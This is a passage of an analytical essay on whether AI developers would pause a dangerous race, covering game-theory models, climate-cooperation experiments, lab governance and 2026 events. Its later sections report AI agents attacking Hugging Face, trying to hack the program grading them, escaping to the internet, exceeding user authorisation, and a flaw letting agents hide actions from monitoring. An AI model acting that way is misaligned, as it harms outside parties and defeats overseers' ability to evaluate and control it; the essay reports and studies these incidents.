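In the booming industry, where every rate is ten times higher, each maximum lag is ten times shorter. At a hazard of 0.6, for example, firms could sustain pacing only if each could see the other's progress within about a month. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could reduce the actual lag by revealing progress before release.

They also assume that a hidden model can neither earn money nor cause a disaster until its owner deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face makes the assumption about disasters doubtful. If hidden models are dangerous too, a firm that cheats faces the danger sooner, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive. But a firm that kept the agreement could then be destroyed by an accident at a lab it believed was keeping to the agreed pace.

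### Two states and a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask a similar question about two states that must each decide, once, whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it can still win. One of the two eventually succeeds. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of the system if it raced and no chance if it paused.

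The 15% figure is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. Among more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

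Whether a state should race or pause depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control divided by the value of winning safely. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50% to 69% but adds a 12% chance of catastrophe, so the state should race only if C is below about 1.6.

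If the rival races, the state gives up much more by pausing. Its chance of a safe win falls from 42% to 18%, while the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing is then worthwhile only if C exceeds about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues name four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the stronger state pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the weaker one races because it has little chance otherwise. The table shows the outcomes from the paper's formulas for evenly matched states and for a case in which the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

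| C | Evenly matched | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A clear lead makes restraint easier if losing control would be bad enough to frighten the weaker state, but leaves the stronger state exposed if it wouldn't. In the second case, a bargain might solve the problem. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the weaker state gives up one kind of technology and the stronger state shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, though whether it works can depend on how far ahead the stronger state is.

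Sharing the prize also makes a moratorium more attractive. If the loser gets 30% of the benefit, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect, because it makes cutting corners less likely to win the race.

These results are encouraging for anyone who thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good. But they assume that a pause removes the danger completely. If a paused project still carried a 10% risk, pausing would achieve far less. It is also unknown what value of C governments act on. Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising, and cite safety institutes, international summits and opinion polls, including one from 2023 in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. But governments don't necessarily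 share voters' concerns, and the researchers acknowledge that a party trying to win the next election may put short-term gains first.

### When the race is a problem of trust

According to the forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the common argument that somebody worse will build advanced AI anyway treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither defect than that both do.

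Whether that description is right depends on the size of the danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show this with a simple model. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the thinking that people do. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. A careful country facing an accelerating one still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

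(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game, where mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable and mutual care is better for both. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the left-hand side is 20. The table shows a country's average payoff when c is 10, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and when c is 30, which makes it a coordination game.

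| This country's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Careful | 70 | 50 |
| Careful | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 20 in both cases, and would be even if c were a million. The country suffers c either way, so c cancels out, just as ruin does in Tan's model. But if the rival is careful, c does not cancel, because the country can avoid it by being careful too.

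The other models differ from Tan's in what happens when the rival races. In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing still reduces the danger slightly, because the careful state might win anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger builds up over time, so a leading firm that slows down gains a safe period whatever its rival does. This is why the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can stop a player in those models even if it doesn't trust its rival at all. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, a country needs some assurance that the other will be careful, however bad the catastrophe would be.

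Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in each of which AGI may arrive and end the game. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach, provided that they do better in the meantime under mutual care than under mutual acceleration. As AGI gets closer, the threat deters less because few rounds remain to carry it out. Restraint that lasts for years may therefore fail near the end, when it matters most. In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more hopeful that dangers that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

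*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race between America and China is a trust problem, not a prisoner's dilemma. It starts from the claim, made by people who want America to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, or to steal the results. A system able to defeat a superpower would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody build such a system, and should race only if it expects the other to.

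In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper's table swaps the last two payoffs, but its argument requires this order.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain mutual restraint.

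Their case depends on mutual restraint being much better than winning. The same paper gives an example in which it isn't. America believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If America considers Chinese domination no better than extinction, it will go ahead.

Katzke and Futerman also treat concentrated power as a danger to the state, but the people who would hold that power might welcome it. A president or lab leader who expected to control the system could want to race even when the country would be better off holding back.

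### What people do when real money is at stake

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment on a similar problem. The experiment tested whether a group would reach a shared target if every member would suffer from missing it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the rules. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the group.

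A fair share was €20. At the 90% risk, players kept €20 each if everyone in their group gave a fair share, but could expect to keep only €4 each if everyone gave nothing. Selfish players should have reached the target easily, yet only about half of these groups did. At the 50% risk, giving a fair share and giving nothing left players with the same amount on average, and at the 10% risk giving nothing left them with more. Across all the risk levels, most groups failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, they typically missed by a small margin, which is the worst result because the players had given up much of their money and still faced the loss.

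The players knew that the target was €120, which gave them a great advantage over AI developers. Scott Barrett, a Columbia economist who has worked on climate treaties, writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe" if everyone knows where the threshold is and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. Any country that does less than its share then pushes everyone, including itself, past the threshold.

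Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, finds that coordination typically collapses when the threshold for catastrophe is uncertain, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference. A variation on the €120 game shows why. Suppose five players have given €20 each, and the sixth has given €18 and has €22 left. If the group falls short, the chance of loss is 90%.

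If the target is exactly €120, giving another €2 raises what she can expect to keep from €2.20 to €20. If the target is instead equally likely to be any even number of euros from €90 to €150, another €2 only slightly improves the group's chance of reaching it, and the amount she can expect to keep falls by about 50 cents. The other five players would gain about €2.90 in total. Giving more would therefore benefit the group at her expense, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

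*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) confirmed this pattern in an experiment. Fear of crossing a known threshold made players virtually certain to avoid catastrophe, even if they didn't know how much they stood to lose. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none, though usually not enough. Players who know the threshold mostly contribute what they pledged, but those who don't know it tend to pledge less than they had proposed and then contribute less than they pledged.

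Lab leaders are in the worse position. They largely agree that losing control would be terrible, but Barrett found that cooperation doesn't require that certainty. They disagree about how capable an AI system must be before it becomes that dangerous, and they may not even agree on how likely each possible threshold is. It is unclear whether knowing these odds would help. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments find groups do better when they know the odds, while others find no significant effect.

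Disagreement about what is safe weakens the most optimistic results from the theory, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know exactly how far they can safely advance. If one firm sincerely believes that safety research has got further than its rival thinks, it will advance to the level it considers safe. The rival will see this as breaking the agreement and may start to race.

Mutual restraint doesn't require perfect knowledge of the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed up to a certain amount of uncertainty and fail beyond it, and their experiment strongly supported this. If the same is true of AI, better tests of when a system becomes dangerous could encourage restraint more than further warnings about extinction would. But if the tests still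 left developers with more than that amount of uncertainty, they might change very little.

### A third developer

Each of these models of the AI race has only two players. Abraham and colleagues leave private firms and additional countries to later research. Roussel and colleagues model two states because few have the necessary computing power and talent, but they expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state with one rival had to think that rival only 11% likely to hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. If the same threshold applied to ten rivals who decided independently, and any one of them could spoil the agreement, each would have to be about 80% likely to hold back.

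In the laboratory games with larger groups, the other players can make up for one who refuses to contribute. If one of Milinski's six players gave nothing, the other five could reach the target by giving €24 each instead of €20. They would each keep €16, which is four times what they could expect after giving nothing. AI developers can't make up for a reckless rival in this way.

Persuasion may not work on the players who matter most. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. This helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group fell behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders.

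A third developer who races regardless would change Fudenberg and Koh's result. Suppose two firms pace at half speed, while a third works at full speed but starts a year's full-speed work behind them. It will catch up in two years. From then on, the danger depends on how advanced the third developer's AI is. The two careful firms would give up profits by going slowly without reducing the danger, so each has a selfish reason to race as well. If the third developer could manage only half speed, it would never catch up, and the other two could pace indefinitely.

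The weaker state in Subversion races because it thinks the gamble is worth taking. It would stop if it thought losing control was bad enough, so even it is not a rogue actor of this kind. Katzke and Futerman argue that rational states would need little monitoring to trust each other, but they concede in a footnote that strong verification might still be necessary to stop non-state actors from misusing AI. The threat of a renewed race can deter two profit-seeking firms from racing, but it has no effect on someone who is already racing as fast as possible.

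## Whether a lab leader can stop, and what the labs did in 2026

Premise 5 is that a leader who wants to stop can make the company stop. In practice, a chief executive shares control with directors, investors, employees and the government, any of whom may want the work to continue.

### Who can overrule a chief executive

Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and in most companies the shareholders choose the directors. How much this restricts a lab leader depends on who owns the company. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so nobody there could remove him for halting AI development or for refusing to. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but he works for Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of its votes. One of those founders is Larry Page, who made the "specieist" remark.

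Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give safety some protection from shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. It also gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the right to elect most of its board. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and under an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, a safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

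Investors can still refuse to provide more money, which a frontier lab constantly needs. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. He thinks the market pushes strongly against a slowdown, even if the leaders sincerely want one. AI stocks fell after Amodei and Altman called for slower progress. He adds that AI investment may make up as much as 2.5% of American output in 2027, so a halt would hurt many people outside the industry, who would presumably complain to politicians.

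Employees can leave for a rival and take their knowledge with them. If a company stopped building, the people most eager to build would probably leave first. But employees can also push a company towards caution. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

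Government can make stopping easier or harder, for example through competition law. An article in Lawfare explains that a lab pausing alone raises little legal concern, because the main American competition statute punishes agreements between competitors. It discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. The legal risk grows as the commitment becomes firmer. A leader therefore has the most legal freedom to pause alone, although that kind of pause hurts his company most and protects him least.

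### OpenAI's five days without Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and the board's legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had no board seats. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

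By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

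The directors had undisputed authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run a lab without researchers or computers, and both were about to go to Microsoft. According to the staff letter, the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Even destroying the company would not have ended the work, because the same people would have continued it at Microsoft.

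There is only weak evidence that the crisis was a fight between safety and speed, though it is often described that way. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost her seat, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was part of the dispute, but in neither account was the board trying to halt development.

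The case therefore tests premise 5 only indirectly. It shows that a board may be unable to replace a popular leader, which could help a leader who wanted to stop. Whether Altman's staff would have stood by him if he had announced a halt depends on why they supported him in 2023. Some were surely loyal to him. They also stood to make a great deal of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many wanted to keep building. All these motives favoured his return, but only loyalty would have favoured supporting him in a halt, and nobody knows whether it would have outweighed the others.

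For part of the crisis, OpenAI's interim chief executive was Emmett Shear, who had said two months earlier that AI development should slow from a speed of ten to a one or a two. He held the job for less than three days and left before trying to slow development.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A lab leader who expects to be pressured to keep going can promise in advance to stop. He can then cite the promise to impatient investors, and it may remain in place after he leaves. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, saying it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities.

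On 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a careful developer who stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

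The new policy writes the objection to premise 4 into a company's rules. The objection has some merit, since a lab in second place cannot delay the first dangerous system by stopping. The policy therefore mostly gives up the pauses that would have delayed that system least. But because the leading American labs are so close together, Anthropic could be ahead of everyone and still decide that its lead was too small to be "significant". The change also shows how little the original promise could bind the company. Anthropic had made the promise to itself, and no outsider could enforce it when it became inconvenient.

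Quartz reported that by June, Anthropic was asking for a way to slow down or pause jointly with other developers. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine. He thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead".

### The escapes and the first pauses

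The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei wrote that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. Anthropic disclosed milder incidents of its own.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI spent two weeks without running the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its largest run restarted.

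The repairs soon failed. On 20 September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, and stopped testing them or running them with tools. It had agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of at most 11 days. The company announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

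The day before that announcement, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

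At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also dropped plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

### Calls for a slower pace

*Pacing the Frontier*, the staff petition published on 28 July 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later. The petition is often described as a demand to slow down, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

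The signatories described competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google's vice-president for AI safety. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which campaigns for more openness from AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that agreement among so many employees of rival firms was striking.

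These signers could leave for a competitor if their own lab slowed down, so their signatures are some evidence that they wouldn't all rebel against a joint slowdown. The signatures are much weaker evidence that they would accept a halt at one company. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, was among the few who went further, and hoped labs would begin designing a mechanism without waiting for the government.

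Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He had also seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a more capable swarm might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

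His plan has three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with the government's help where competition law hindered this. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

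The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* sets out the international agreements Amodei thought possible, from the easiest to the hardest.

1. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on AI that develops improved versions of itself.
4. A limit on the overall rate of development, or even a pause.

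The easiest agreement would require the labs to give up almost nothing, since none of them wants to sell biological weapons. Only the third and fourth agreements would hold back the systems Amodei most fears losing control of, and he called a global pause unlikely. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down.

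*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, finds a tension in the plan, which it compares to Subversion, the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where only the weaker state races. The column argues that the weaker state will stop once it fears a catastrophe enough, and that cutting off its chips doesn't make it more afraid. But a chip shortage could still slow that state down, which is presumably what Amodei wants.

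### How the other leaders responded

Altman agreed the same weekend that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised to admit evaluators too. He said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring are expensive. He added that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a new law or an exemption from competition rules, and that American competitive pressure could never justify recklessness.

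Musk first replied, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release what they developed. Withholding releases would not prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began with an unreleased model. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

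Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Zuckerberg did not. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports him as implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, since Meta had already delayed a model on its own for safety and security reasons. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July petition. But Zuckerberg controls the company, so Zhao's fear will not stop development there if the two disagree.

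President Trump rejected the proposal outright. Within three days of the essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. In China, the state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, thought a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" in practice.

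### What followed from October to December

Anthropic carried out a good part of its pledge. On 15 October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits.

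Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but says it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". He writes that even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect.

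In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slower pace only if each finds out soon enough when the other cheats. The most useful facts for detecting cheating are how much compute a rival is using and how far along its next model is. But Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly. METR's reports may therefore reassure the public about safety but not let a competitor check whether Anthropic has kept to an agreed pace.

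In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Anthropic may extend the delay if security and alignment haven't improved enough. Small-scale research continues. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

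Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait per AI generation is absurdly short. If AI needed six more generations to reach the level he fears, the waits would add only 84 days. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and understood Amodei to be proposing that it slow to 50. He now thinks the proposal would slow the car only to 85, and that the driver should stop.

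Such a wait slows a company more if it produces new models quickly. If each generation took ten weeks and all progress stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would reduce the company's speed by a sixth, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would roughly halve it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Amodei has asked for a law that would make every lab wait several times longer than Anthropic has agreed to wait on its own.

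### What stopped, and why

The table lists the main pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. The first row relies on *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. It cites a statement on X in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

| Company and month (2026) | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
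| Anthropic, February | Release of Mythos | Four months |
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | At most 11 days |
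| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned launch dropped |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The longest of these delays was to a release, and a company can keep using and improving a model it has not released. The pauses in training lasted weeks. Neither company stopped its overall programme, and nobody seems to have tried to. So the record supports a modest version of premise 5, that a leader can delay a product or a training run for a while without losing his job. It leaves open what would happen to a leader who shut down the whole programme.

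Ordinary business interests could explain most of what OpenAI did, even without fear of catastrophe. Its agents had broken into another company's computers, which exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. Any firm would stop to fix such a fault, and OpenAI resumed work once it thought it had fixed the flaws. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so selling GPT-6.1 Astra could have been expensive even if it posed no danger to humanity. Leaders may well have been frightened too, as Altman says he was, but we can't tell from their conduct how much fear influenced their decisions.

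Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence because it appears to have been voluntary. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had triggered it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. But part of the purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Safety and profit both favoured the delay, since a thief who copied the weights could cause a disaster and would also take Anthropic's most valuable asset.

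### Whether it was all for show

A simpler explanation, according to sceptics, is that Anthropic was ahead and about to sell shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company in the lead decide how the race should be run. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing its share offering and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, warned that a few powerful companies from one country would write the rules for everyone. This worry about regulation is old. The economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires the rules that govern it and shapes them for its own benefit, which is one answer to Trump's question.

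Tech Trenches is equally suspicious of the delay. The planned start date for pretraining appears only in Anthropic's own documents, and the company alone will decide when it is safe to begin. According to the blog, Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. It released two new models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. At the end of the month, the essay presented the delay as an act of safety leadership and the shares rose by about 7%, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

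The prospectus can also be read the other way. A false statement to investors carries legal penalties, so even the blog's author believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic has also warned shareholders that safety work may slow it down, which gives its leaders some protection if they do slow down and slightly strengthens premise 5.

The charge of protecting incumbents fits some of these acts better than others. A limit on the whole industry might well suit the leading company, because it would hold every company in its current position. A delay that only Anthropic observes has the opposite effect, since its rivals can use the six weeks to catch up. The share-offering theory, that the leaders were trying to please investors, is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to postpone its own offering while it worked on safety, and with the fall in AI stocks after the September essay.

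These actions don't prove that the leaders' motives were pure, but the self-interest argument only requires that leaders be willing to give up something large when the danger is large. So far they have given up weeks of training, a few months of sales on particular models and, in Altman's case, an early share offering. These sacrifices are real but small compared with abandoning a business worth more than a trillion dollars, which a leader would have to do if he concluded that the next system might kill him.

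### Whether the incidents worked as warnings

Events in the months after July give some support to both Tan, who predicted that a scare would change little without new rules, and Shah, who expected developers to learn from it.

The attack on Hugging Face changed what people did. OpenAI rebuilt its defences, evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices, and by the end of September Trump, who had just dismissed the danger as a hoax, had signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. All this would probably not have happened so quickly without a scare.

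But the lesson didn't prevent a second escape. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and little more than three weeks later a model reached the internet through a different gap. Shah's argument depends on developers finding the underlying cause of a failure. OpenAI seems instead to have improved its containment while the agents kept looking for gaps, and the evaluators' findings in October suggest that others remained. OpenAI had another chance to learn because each escape was survivable, but it might not get one if a much more capable system escapes.

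Companies also responded unevenly to the warning. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as though the attack had been its own, but the two that paused training were the ones whose own agents had broken out. Google, whose AI chief, Hassabis, had supported the call for a slower pace, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Hassabis may have judged those models safe, or he may not have had the power to hold them back, but the reason makes no difference to a rival deciding whether to wait.

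## Who might proceed when everyone else has stopped

Premise 6, that every actor able to proceed would hold back, could be false even if every leading developer joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a complete halt and they all kept their word. The premise also covers states, criminals and individuals who never joined the agreement.

### Only as safe as the least careful

Economists study a similar problem in public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to provide them. They usually assume that people's contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that for some goods, called weakest-link goods, only the smallest contribution counts. On a low-lying island where each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast, the sea comes in at the lowest point and floods everybody. The opposite is a best-shot good, for which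 only the largest contribution counts, such as a vaccine that one laboratory discovers and everyone can use.

Restraint in AI development closely resembles a weakest-link good, because one capable developer who continues can endanger all those who have stopped. Selfish people ought to be good at providing such goods. A family that neglects its section of a shared flood wall floods its own house, and the neighbours can't make up for it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this in laboratory experiments. People were least inclined to leave the effort to others with weakest-link goods, and most inclined to with best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts. This gives some support to the self-interest argument, because it shows selfish people taking care when their own safety depends on it.

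However, a family that leaves its wall low saves only the cost of raising it, while a developer who continues after the others have stopped might win the whole prize. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* covers weakest links and mutual restraint in separate chapters, and the temptation to break an agreement is a good reason to treat them separately.

A weakest-link good can also fail because someone is unable to contribute. Every country stood to gain from the eradication of smallpox, but some couldn't eliminate the disease without help. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds that raising the money was difficult even though the benefits were more than 400 times the cost. With AI, incapacity is harmless, since a country without chips or engineers can't proceed. The weak link is an actor who can build dangerous AI and won't hold back, and other countries can't solve that problem by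 offering assistance.

### Five reasons to carry on

An honest disbeliever wants to live as much as anyone, but he thinks the danger is imaginary. He may be conscientious and well informed. Under the unilateralist's curse, a large group of capable developers will probably include someone like him. Fear of death can't restrain him until he changes his mind about the evidence, though he is open to persuasion.

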